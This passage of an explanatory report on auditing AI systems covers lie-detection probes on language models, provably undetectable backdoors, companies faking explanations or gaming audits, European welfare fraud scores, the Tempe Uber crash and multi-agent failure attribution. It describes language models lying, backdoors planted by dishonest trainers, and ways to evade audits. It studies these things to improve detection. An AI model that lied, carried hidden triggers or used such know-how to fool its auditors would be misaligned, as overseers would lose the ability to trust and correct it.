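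The near-perfect scores did not carry over to other kinds of lie. Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes, without retraining them, on three new kinds:

- A user announces a harmful purpose, and the model denies that it knows the answer to a dangerous question.
- In a similar situation, the model picks a different multiple-choice answer from the one it normally gives.
- The model describes its own character as the opposite of what it usually claims.

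With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. On the multiple-choice lies, the probes did no better than guessing (0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral), and more access tended to make them worse. More training conversations also lowered the scores slightly on average. The probes may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, and the harmful-purpose conversations contained no such instruction. An auditor who tested such a detector only on familiar lies would have reported that it was almost perfect.

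These experiments don't refute the case for white-box access, because they leave out most of the access Casper and colleagues recommend. They used probes on the models' activations, but did not use gradients to search for failures, retrain the models or examine their training data. All the audited models were also opaque, so the results concern how much an auditor gains from seeing more of such a model and leave open what she would gain from a simpler, readable one.

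### When even the whole model is not enough

An auditor may have a complete copy of a model and still be unable to answer questions about it in a reasonable time. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares decision trees, linear models and neural networks by how much computation it takes to explain a decision. A linear model adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a limit, as a points system does. To keep the mathematics simple, the paper considers only models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no decision.

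In the table, "easy" means that computing time grows polynomially, which is a manageable rate, as the model gets larger. "Hard" means that with every known method, computing time can grow much faster than this in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe that no method avoids this. The terms in brackets are the formal classes of difficulty.

| Question about a refused applicant | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
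|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to her file that would reverse the decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Do these particular facts guarantee a refusal, whatever the rest of the file contains? | Easy | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees a refusal? | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| How many of the possible applicants who share certain facts with her would get the loan? | Easy | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

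For a points score, finding the smallest change is simple. The auditor ranks the items by how many points the applicant could gain on each, then adds those gains to the applicant's score, largest first, until it reaches the limit. The woman in the invented loan case is 30 points short and would gain 60 from the correct move-in date, so one change is enough. In a neural network the inputs can interact, so two changes that do nothing separately may reverse the decision together. The auditor therefore can't just rank the inputs and may have to try a vast number of combinations.

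Decision trees are not always easy to explain, despite their reputation. Suppose a tree refuses an applicant on the basis of ten yes-or-no facts. Three of those facts may be enough to guarantee the refusal, if the tree refuses everyone who shares them. An auditor can easily check any particular set of three, but finding the smallest set that works is harder, because the number of possible sets doubles with each added fact. With ten facts there are 1,024 sets, which a computer can check in an instant, but with a hundred there are more than 10³⁰. Barceló and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete even for decision trees, so there is almost certainly no fast method that finds the smallest set for every tree.

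Counting is the only task linear models do badly at, and this hardly affects a points table in practice. Counting is manageable when the weights are small whole numbers, as points usually are, and an auditor can quickly compute a close approximation for any linear model. Under standard assumptions, neither method works for neural networks.

The smallest change matters legally because, under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, lenders in the EU may explain a refusal by describing such changes. A lender can work out the smallest change exactly if it uses a points score. With a large neural network, it can test particular changes but may never be sure it has found the smallest.

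These results concern the worst case, and Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that typical models may be easier to explain. They also don't claim to measure what people understand. A linear model with 50,000 inputs counts as easy in their sense, though nobody could read it. Under another unproven assumption, and for a restricted type of network, they show that finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with 6, by a finer measure of difficulty. This gives some support to the common view that deeper networks are harder to explain.

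The limits are more severe when someone has deliberately hidden a fault. Suppose a bank pays an outside firm to train its loan model, and the firm plants a backdoor so that a few tiny, secret changes to an application get it approved. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases no efficient method can detect such a backdoor.

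"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that if secure digital signatures exist, as internet security requires, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any model and nobody can feasibly find it through queries. Even someone who can query both the clean and the altered versions can't feasibly find an input on which they differ. This result covers only black-box audits, so an auditor with the weights might still find the backdoor.

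Another result shows that even an auditor who has the complete network and all the training data can't feasibly tell whether a dishonest trainer has tampered with the model. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. The proof covers only certain simple networks with randomly chosen internal features, and it assumes that certain mathematical problems, one of them closely related to problems used in cryptography, are hard to solve.

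The proof rules out a general guarantee that anyone with the weights can find whatever a dishonest developer has hidden in them. For the networks it covers, the auditor would have to control part of the training, for instance by supplying the random numbers herself. A ten-line points table doesn't have this problem, because an auditor can read all of it. The proof doesn't show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that auditors can't find the ones in today's language models. Auditing games, in which researchers plant faults for auditors to find, are a better guide to how often real tools succeed.

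### Explanations that the company supplies

An auditor who can't look inside a system may ask the company to explain its decisions, but the company's explanations are weak evidence because it can make them up. In *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2020) compare the company to a nightclub bouncer who turns a guest away for a discriminatory reason and then gives a harmless one. They prove that nobody can detect such a lie from a single explanation, because for any one refusal the company can construct an innocent rule that gives the same result and explain that rule instead of the one it used.

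Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan because of her neighbourhood but tells her that it refuses everyone with an income below 30,000 euros. Her income is 28,000, so the explanation fits her case. To expose the lie, she would have to find someone with an income below 30,000 who got a loan. Le Merrer and Trédan show that even an observer who collects several explanations and checks them for such contradictions has a low chance of catching a dishonest company in practical settings.

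Even a large group of customers who pool their decisions and explanations may have too few cases to check whether they are consistent. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) shows that this check can require an impractically large number of cases, especially when the model has many inputs. Each explanation applies only to cases similar to the one it explains, so the auditor needs several cases that are close enough to compare. With just 30 yes-or-no facts, there are over a billion possible applicants, and close matches may be very rare. The narrower the range of cases an explanation covers, the more cases the auditor needs, so a company that wants to avoid contradictions has a reason to give very specific explanations.

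An auditor who can choose her own queries can resubmit the woman's application with an income of 32,000 euros and see whether the answer changes. But she depends on the bank to answer her queries the same way it answers real customers.

### Audits that are harder to cheat

Companies sometimes treat an auditor's queries differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a Reuters investigation of Meta's public library of advertisements. Japanese regulators searched the library for scam advertisements by keyword and celebrity name. Reuters reported that Meta tracked which terms the regulators used, ran the same searches, and deleted the scams that came up. The regulators then saw fewer scams, although Meta had not introduced a systematic filter.

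A company that knows the auditor's queries may need to falsify very few answers to pass. Godinot and colleagues show that the minimum number is the amount by which the gap between the two groups exceeds the permitted level, multiplied by the number of queries from the smaller group. If an auditor sends 200 queries from each group and the approval gap is one percentage point above the limit, the company has to change only two answers (0.01 × 200).

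Their remedy is to hide which queries count. It works in four steps:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a long list of candidate inputs.
2. The company records its model's answer to every input on the list and commits to these answers cryptographically, so that it can't change them later.
3. The auditor looks up the answers to a random part of the list using private information retrieval, a technique for reading entries in a database without its owner learning which ones.
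4. The auditor calculates the gap from those answers. She also compares a few of them with answers she already has from another source, such as the company's ordinary public service. These are called canaries, and if one of them doesn't match, she has caught the company cheating.

A single lookup takes about 0.12 seconds in a one-gigabyte database. The company doesn't have to change its model or reveal more answers to the auditor than in an ordinary audit.

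Godinot and colleagues calculated how often an auditor with 50 canaries would catch a company that wanted to hide half of its gap. For a model that predicts credit-card defaults, with gender as the protected characteristic, the chance rose from 20% in an ordinary audit to 36% with hidden queries. For a model trained on reoffending data, with race as the protected characteristic, it rose from 68% to 90%. For a hate-speech classifier, it rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%, because one language group was very small and the gap was tiny, so the company had few answers to change.

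The roughly doubled chance of detection depends on how cautious the company is. In the ordinary audit, the simulated company removes half of its gap, which is just enough to pass. With hidden queries, it can't be sure which answers the auditor will draw, so in these examples it removes the whole gap to be safe, which means changing about twice the share of its answers. A less cautious company could remove half of the gap across the whole list. It would then be no more likely to be detected through a canary than in the ordinary audit, but it would have only about an even chance of passing. Hidden queries therefore don't necessarily make cheating easier to detect, but they make the company choose between a greater risk of detection and a greater risk of failing the audit.

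The company also still knows the candidate list, so it could behave well on everything on the list and badly elsewhere. The list therefore has to resemble the company's real customers. An auditor who doesn't know who those customers are may have to rely on the company's own data to draw up the list.

Other designs address the same problem. An auditor can use private knowledge of the right answers, which works as long as the company doesn't know exactly what she knows. A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a claim about its model, such as that its training followed a fair procedure, without revealing the model. According to Godinot and colleagues, such proofs give strong guarantees but usually need the company's active cooperation and can take a lot of computing power. The company can also run the model on secure hardware, but then the auditor has to trust the manufacturer.

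## Are simple, readable models audited better in practice?

A readable model lets an outsider see quickly which facts count against people. To find out how often the model is wrong, and about whom, the outsider still needs records of what happened to the people it scored. Auditors found both to be true when they examined three European systems that help choose which benefit claimants to investigate: a complex model in Rotterdam, a more readable one in Amsterdam and a simple score in France. Experiments also suggest that a readable model can make the people who use it less likely to correct its mistakes.

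### The argument for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should use readable models for decisions such as bail and medical treatment, instead of opaque models with post-hoc explanations. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, so a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it matches the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and a judge or auditor can't tell which cases those are.

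An explanation can also match a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely someone is to be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Age and criminal history correlate with race, and COMPAS may combine them in a way that ProPublica's linear model could not reproduce.

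Her alternative is a list of rules that an algorithm learned from data:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. The list is also much easier to check for wrong inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

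COMPAS itself might be readable. Rudin notes that, according to its documentation, experts designed it by hand, and that people could interpret it if the company published it. An auditor may therefore need access to the model more than she needs a simpler one.

### What readability costs in accuracy

Rudin argues that simple models often do about as well as neural networks or large collections of decision trees on well-prepared structured data (tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income). She calls the common assumption that readable models must be less accurate a myth, at least for this kind of data.

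Rudin gives two further examples from her own work. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the results, finding errors in the data and correcting them, which was easier with readable models. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead. It won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between the readable and opaque entries.

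Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. What she calls the Rashomon set contains every possible model whose accuracy is close to the best. Because the data are limited, the set may include many quite different models. If it is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. She suspects that such sets are common, because very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data.

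But someone still has to find the simple model. The algorithm behind the list of rules looks for the lowest value of

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

The designer chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if this reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Searching all the possible lists could take longer than the age of the universe, so the algorithm uses mathematical shortcuts to eliminate most of them. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

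These examples show that readable models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones, but they come largely from projects that Rudin took part in, so they are weak evidence of how often this is true. The theoretical argument is also inconclusive, since a set of good models may contain no simple one. The later welfare systems add only a little evidence. Rotterdam's model had 315 inputs and was only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud, so complexity doesn't guarantee accuracy. But a fair test would need to compare it with a simple model built from the same data.

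Rudin proposes a rule that could supply such tests by requiring any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable alternatives are. Her stronger proposal would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The reporting rule seems useful even to people who doubt her claim, because *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model.

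Rudin's claim is much weaker for images. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a points table for pixels would be useless. She describes a neural network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training images, and identifies a sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of other sparrows. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. An auditor can see which parts the network matched, but can't read its learned measure of similarity like a points table.

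Language is even harder for simple models to handle. A table that gave points for individual words would score "the bank sued the tenant" and "the tenant sued the bank" the same. Nobody has a short list of rules that can summarise a contract or answer questions as a large language model can, so the choice for these tasks is mostly between different kinds of partly readable systems.

### Do people catch a clear model's mistakes?

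In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested how people use a clear model. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

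In the first experiment, participants guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the clear model with two features were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the opaque eight-feature model. On average, their estimates would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's prediction.

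The researchers also included apartments that the model badly overpriced. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms there were, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. Participants who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than those who could not.

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers changed | Did people correct the three-bathroom error less with a clear model? |
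|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Nothing (the original design) | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Cut prices to a tenth | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | Asked for people's own estimates before showing them the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Warned some people that the apartment was unusual | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The effect in the first two experiments depended on how unusual the apartment was. For a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, people given a clear model departed from its prediction about as much as people given an opaque one.

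Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the odd combination of rooms because the formula gave them too much to look at. The fourth experiment fits this explanation, because a simple warning removed the difference. The third experiment suggests that making people study the case before they see the model could also help. In the first two experiments, the clear model with eight features displayed the most information and also led to the worst estimates for ordinary apartments.

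The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and an expert auditor might behave differently. Her task would also differ, because she could study the formula itself and look for where it would go wrong, while the participants had to judge one apartment after another. The researchers studied the formula this way when they designed the experiment. They saw the large value it gave to bathrooms and invented an apartment to exploit it. They say an opaque model would have made this harder.

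So a clear formula can help auditors while hindering the model's users. This is a problem for the American medical exemption, which relies on a doctor to review the basis of each recommendation, because a doctor who fully understands the formula may still miss that a patient is unusual.

### Rotterdam: a complex model with its training data

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. Each year, the city investigated those with the highest scores, about 1,000 people on average, and sometimes visited their homes. Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, sent more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries to obtain systems of this kind. Rotterdam gave the newsroom the code and eventually the model.

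Rotterdam refused to release the training data and sent charts instead. But the chart file also contained the real data, without names or postcodes, and the journalists used that data. The city later confirmed that it had disclosed the data by accident.

The model was a gradient boosting machine made of 500 decision trees. Each tree applies up to nine tests to a person's data and adds a value to the score, and each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A single tree is easy to read, but nobody can keep track of how up to 4,500 tests combine to produce a score.

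The journalists still learned a lot from the inputs, code and training data that accompanied the decision trees. According to Lighthouse Reports, the 315 inputs included caseworkers' comments on people's physical appearance and about 20 measures of language. The code contained a test for whether the model flagged some groups too often, but Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used it. The training data included only 52 people under 27, although age was by far the most important input and being young raised the score. The Rotterdam Court of Audit had already identified fluency in Dutch as an input that could lead to discrimination.

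The journalists ran the model to measure the effect of each input. For gender, they made two copies of the data, one that listed everyone as a man and one that listed everyone as a woman, and compared the scores. With everything else equal, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be in the high-risk group. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be in that group as people with good Dutch.

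The journalists also compared the groups in the unaltered data, where parents appeared in the high-risk group about 1.7 times as often as expected from their share of the data. But when the journalists changed every record to that of a parent with one child, this figure was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other things that parents often share. Women's average scores were 0.01 higher than men's in the unaltered data and nearly 0.02 higher when the journalists changed only gender, because other differences between men and women partly hid the effect of gender.

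A points table would have made the test with two copies almost unnecessary, because an auditor could have read the points for gender directly. In Rotterdam's model, the effect of being a woman depended on a person's other answers, so the journalists had to recalculate everyone's score. They could have done this by querying the model without seeing its trees, but they would still have needed realistic cases.

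They could not determine from the model or the training data whether the model was wrong more often about women than about men, because the city withheld the labels that recorded who had broken the rules. Even those labels might have been misleading, because some came from tip-offs or from investigations that targeted particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, before the journalists published their results. The city acknowledged that their findings about bias were valid and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions.

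### Amsterdam: one curve per feature

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with a model called Smart Check, which selected new welfare applications for investigation. It used 15 features and left out gender, nationality and ethnic background. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which also consists of many small decision trees. In the basic version of this type of model, each tree can use only one feature.

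This restriction is what makes the model readable. The training procedure takes the features in turn, makes a small correction using one of them, moves to the next, and repeats this many times. All the trees for a feature then add up to a single curve, which shows how much each value of the feature raises or lowers the score. Some versions also add a few charts for pairs of features. Without these, the calculation is

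s = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

risk score = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

where b is a starting value, x₁ is the applicant's value for the first feature, and f₁(x₁) is the height of the first curve at that value. The second line turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Amsterdam flagged scores above 0.56, which corresponds to a total of about 0.24.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an applicant starts at −0.3. Her savings add 0.4, a recent earlier application adds 0.3, and the other features cancel out. Her total is 0.4 and her score is 0.60, so the model flags her. Without the earlier application, her total would be 0.1 and her score 0.52, and the model would not flag her. An auditor can work this out from the curves with a calculator.

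The curves don't show how many Dutch and foreign applicants have each value, or which of them did anything wrong. To find out, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators checked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
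|---|---|---|
| Share that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share that the model flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Among applicants who did not need investigation, share that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Among applicants it flagged, share that did not need investigation | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the last, because a flag was more likely to be a mistake if the applicant was Dutch. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones merited investigation. When these rates differ between groups, an imperfect model generally cannot perform equally for both groups on all four measures.

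Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation harms the applicant. To retrain the model, the city reweighted past cases. Among cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western nationalities. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. This removed most of the gap between these two groups, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

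From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the corrected model on real applications. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and it was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that needed investigating. In November, the city announced it would drop the project.

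Outcome data revealed all of these biases. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low for real applications. More than half the training cases had merited investigation, while the old process flagged only about 7% of claimants. A higher cut-off could have reduced needless investigations. Neither the curves nor the results showed why the bias had changed direction.

Privacy law also prevented the journalists from seeing individual outcomes, so they designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust the totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. A readable model did not solve this problem, because the missing evidence was about the applicants.

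### France: calculating a score from its published weights

The French family-benefits agency, CNAF, has used a simpler kind of score since 2010. According to a parliamentary question at the Assemblée nationale, each factor has a weight between −0.81 and +0.89, and the system adds up the weights that apply and converts the total into a risk score between 0 and 1.

One director in the agency's network of local offices (the CAF) had argued that the score was neutral because nobody could explain why it singled out a file. The digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net disagreed and spent months trying to get the code. The agency first sent a version with almost all the factor names blacked out. The group eventually obtained the two models used from 2010 to 2018, but six factor names were still missing from the older model and three from the newer one.

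The group could see from the weights alone that low income, unemployment and receiving minimum-income benefit all raised the score. Receiving a disability benefit for people in work also raised it, and had one of the largest effects. The group then calculated scores for five invented households, each with two children. A well-off couple scored far lower than a couple on minimum-income benefit.

The calculation also revealed an effect that was not obvious from the list of factors. The score had no item for single mothers, but it counted the months that the heads of a household had worked in the past year, which can reach 24 for a couple but only 12 for a single parent. La Quadrature du Net found this without the personal data that the journalists had used in Rotterdam. But it had to make assumptions about some 30 details of each invented household, and it could not calculate how often the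 agency wrongly investigated real ones.

In January 2026, the agency introduced a new model and published its code. CAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) says that the agency chose logistic regression, which also adds up weights, partly because people can understand it. The model looks for overpayments that total at least 600 euros and last at least six months. It leaves out gender, nationality and address.

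CAF publishes the effect of each factor as an odds ratio, which multiplies the odds of a large overpayment (the chance that there is one divided by the chance that there isn't). In one version of the model, an in-work benefit of more than 250 euros a month multiplies the odds by 2.7, and total benefits between 200 and 1,400 euros a month multiply them by 1.5. A household with both has about four times the odds (2.7 × 1.5) of one that gets no in-work benefit and less than 200 euros in total, if everything else is the same.

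An auditor can't tell from one weight whether the model will flag a group more often, because a weight only shows the effect of one characteristic if everything else is the same. Receiving more than 525 euros a month in family allowances multiplies the odds by 0.8. But 29% of these families had a large overpayment in the agency's random sample, compared with 19% of households without the allowance. They probably have other characteristics that raise the risk, such as higher total benefits.

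CAF says a full evaluation will also require data from real use. Inspectors get a list of files ranked by risk but can depart from it, for instance to save travel time. CAF plans to compare the model with random selection and with a rule that picks the households receiving the largest benefits. The comparison could show whether the model is worth using, but not whether a more complex one would be more accurate.

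CAF has narrowed its disagreement with La Quadrature du Net by publishing the model's weights. Both sides can now largely agree about what the score does and argue about whether it is justified. CAF accepts that its new model targets poorer households more than well-off ones, but says this is unavoidable because many benefits depend on income. It also says that households with no income are less at risk than those with a small one. La Quadrature du Net had argued in advance that any model built to find overpayments would single out people in difficulty, whichever factors it used.

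The lawyers' union SAF is among 25 organisations that have asked France's highest administrative court to ban the scoring. SAF's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026) welcomes the publication of the code but says transparency is not enough. According to SAF, an internal CNAF study from 2025 acknowledged the algorithm's discriminatory effects.

### Readable models that nobody audited

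Simple models can still go unchecked. CNAF told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias, although a statistician could have read the weights at any time. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, more than a hundred Dutch municipalities used a fraud score for two decades. The score consisted of a spreadsheet and a short program, and Lighthouse Reports obtained it and reconstructed its calculations. Australia's Robodebt scheme also ran for years on a simple rule, which calculated welfare debts by averaging people's incomes.

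Secrecy delayed the outside auditors more than complexity did. The journalists took nearly two years to get the material for Rotterdam's 500-tree model, and La Quadrature du Net took many months to get a list of weights that it could use almost at once. Amsterdam released its documents and code immediately, but the audit still took eight months, much of it spent on tests that only the city could run.

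## Does dividing a system into modules make failures traceable?

Nobody has a points table that can drive a car or research a question on the web, but engineers can divide systems that do these tasks into modules, as in the modular version of the invented loan system. After a failure, an investigator checks the records for the first module that turned a correct input into a wrong output. This method could work even if every module is an opaque neural network.

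Tracing a failure to a module depends on complete records and on someone being able to tell whether each stage's output was right. It also assumes the fault lies inside a module. After a fatal crash in Arizona, these conditions held well enough for investigators to learn a great deal from the records.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a modified Volvo, with an Uber operator at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

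Uber's software worked in stages. It detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and classified each one as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or unknown object. It then predicted where the object would go and planned the car's movements around it. Because the software recorded these intermediate results, the NTSB could reconstruct how it had responded to the woman.

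| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
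| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The first wrong output was the classification of the pedestrian as a vehicle, 5.6 seconds before impact. This error need not have been fatal, because the sensors kept detecting her until the crash. But whenever an object's classification changed, the next stage predicted its path without using its earlier positions. The software therefore couldn't determine that she was moving across the road. It treated her as stationary or, once a label had lasted a moment, predicted that she would travel along her lane as a vehicle or bicycle would. Uber had also not designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

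The recorded speeds show that automatic braking could have stopped the car in time if it had begun 3.9 seconds before impact, but not 1.2 seconds before. At 3.9 seconds, the car was doing about 20 metres per second and was about 74 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, so the car would have needed about 29 metres to stop (20² ÷ (2 × 7)), plus some distance for the brakes to build up force. At 1.2 seconds, when the software finally recognised an emergency, the car had roughly 22 metres left and needed about 27.

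Even then, the software held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It didn't alert the operator when this second began. Afterward, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking couldn't, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

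The record showed whether the car had missed the woman, mispredicted her path or held back the brakes, which an investigator couldn't have told from the failure to brake alone. It also pointed to specific repairs. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and removed the one-second delay. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version and reported that it would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. That version contained other changes too, so the simulation doesn't show how much each repair contributed.

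### What the Tempe logs left out

The driving software reported no sensor or system failure on the trip. It mostly did what Uber designed it to do, and its logs didn't contain Uber's reasons for the design or for how the company ran the tests.

NTSB found those causes by other means. Phone records showed that the operator had been streaming a television show, and video from inside the car showed that she had spent 34% of the driving time looking down. Uber could have used such video to check on its operators but rarely did, and it had stopped putting a second operator in each car. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight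 of testing.

One contributing decision was to have Uber's software switch off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever the software was driving. Each system worked on its own, but both companies considered them incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

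The record also came from Uber, the company under investigation. The NTSB checked the car's movements in that record against data from Volvo's recorders, and they matched. But Volvo's recorders did not capture how Uber's software had classified the woman, so the NTSB had to rely on Uber's data for the most important point.

### Driving systems trained end to end

In some newer driving systems, called end-to-end systems, engineers train one large network to turn camera images into steering and speed, with no separate stage that classifies objects. Tesla moved its driver-assistance software to this design in 2024, and the British company Wayve has built its business on it. Supporters of the design argue that fixed interfaces throw away information. In Tempe, for example, a change of label discarded several seconds of useful observations.

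The drawback is that nobody has a table like the one above. After a crash, an investigator might have the images, the steering commands and millions of activations. If she also has the exact version of the network, she can replay the images with the bicycle removed or the pedestrian moved, and see whether the car brakes. This test has the same weakness as the loan auditor's test of resubmitting a corrected file, because she has to guess what to change.

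Makers offer two partial substitutes, one of which is to train the network to also produce readable intermediate results. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, said in October 2025 that its network can output a three-dimensional map of the surroundings. In December 2025, Waymo, which runs robotaxis, said it trains its components together but still has them output explicit objects and road features, which it can check. Such outputs are useful evidence if the steering depends on them. If they come from a side branch of the network, the map may show a pedestrian even though the steering does not respond to her.

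The other substitute is written reasoning. Wayve's LINGO-2 (2024) comments on its driving as it drives, and Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) writes a short causal explanation before it plans a path. Wayve acknowledged that it had yet to measure how well the explanations matched the model's decisions. Nvidia reported that further training raised a measure of consistency between the explanation and the planned path by 37%. A consistent explanation can still leave out the real cause, which is a problem with written reasoning in general.

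Regulators have mostly avoided choosing between the designs. In the United States, companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whichever design they use. In October 2025 the agency opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars had run red lights or driven against traffic while using Tesla's driving software. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed on a draft global regulation on automated driving that relies on tests, audits of how the manufacturer manages safety, and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough. A maker of an end-to-end system can supply all of these. How much an investigator could reconstruct after a crash would then depend heavily on what the maker had chosen to record.

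### Which agent made the mistake?

Systems made up of several language-model agents look ideal for this kind of tracing. One agent may plan a task, another search the web and a third write code, and they exchange messages in ordinary language, which anyone can read in the log.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model could find the fault in such logs. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems and had three experts label the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step where a correction, with the later steps following correctly, would have turned the failure into a success. The experts needed 84 hours in total, nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

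A model that read the whole log at once was best at naming the right agent, and did so in 53.5% of cases. The best method for finding the right step was to read step by step and stop at the first apparent mistake, which worked in 14.2% of cases. Random guessing, averaged in the same way, would have scored about 21% for agents and 12% for steps. The step-by-step method was therefore barely better than chance at finding steps, and the whole-log method was worse than chance at it. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all the methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

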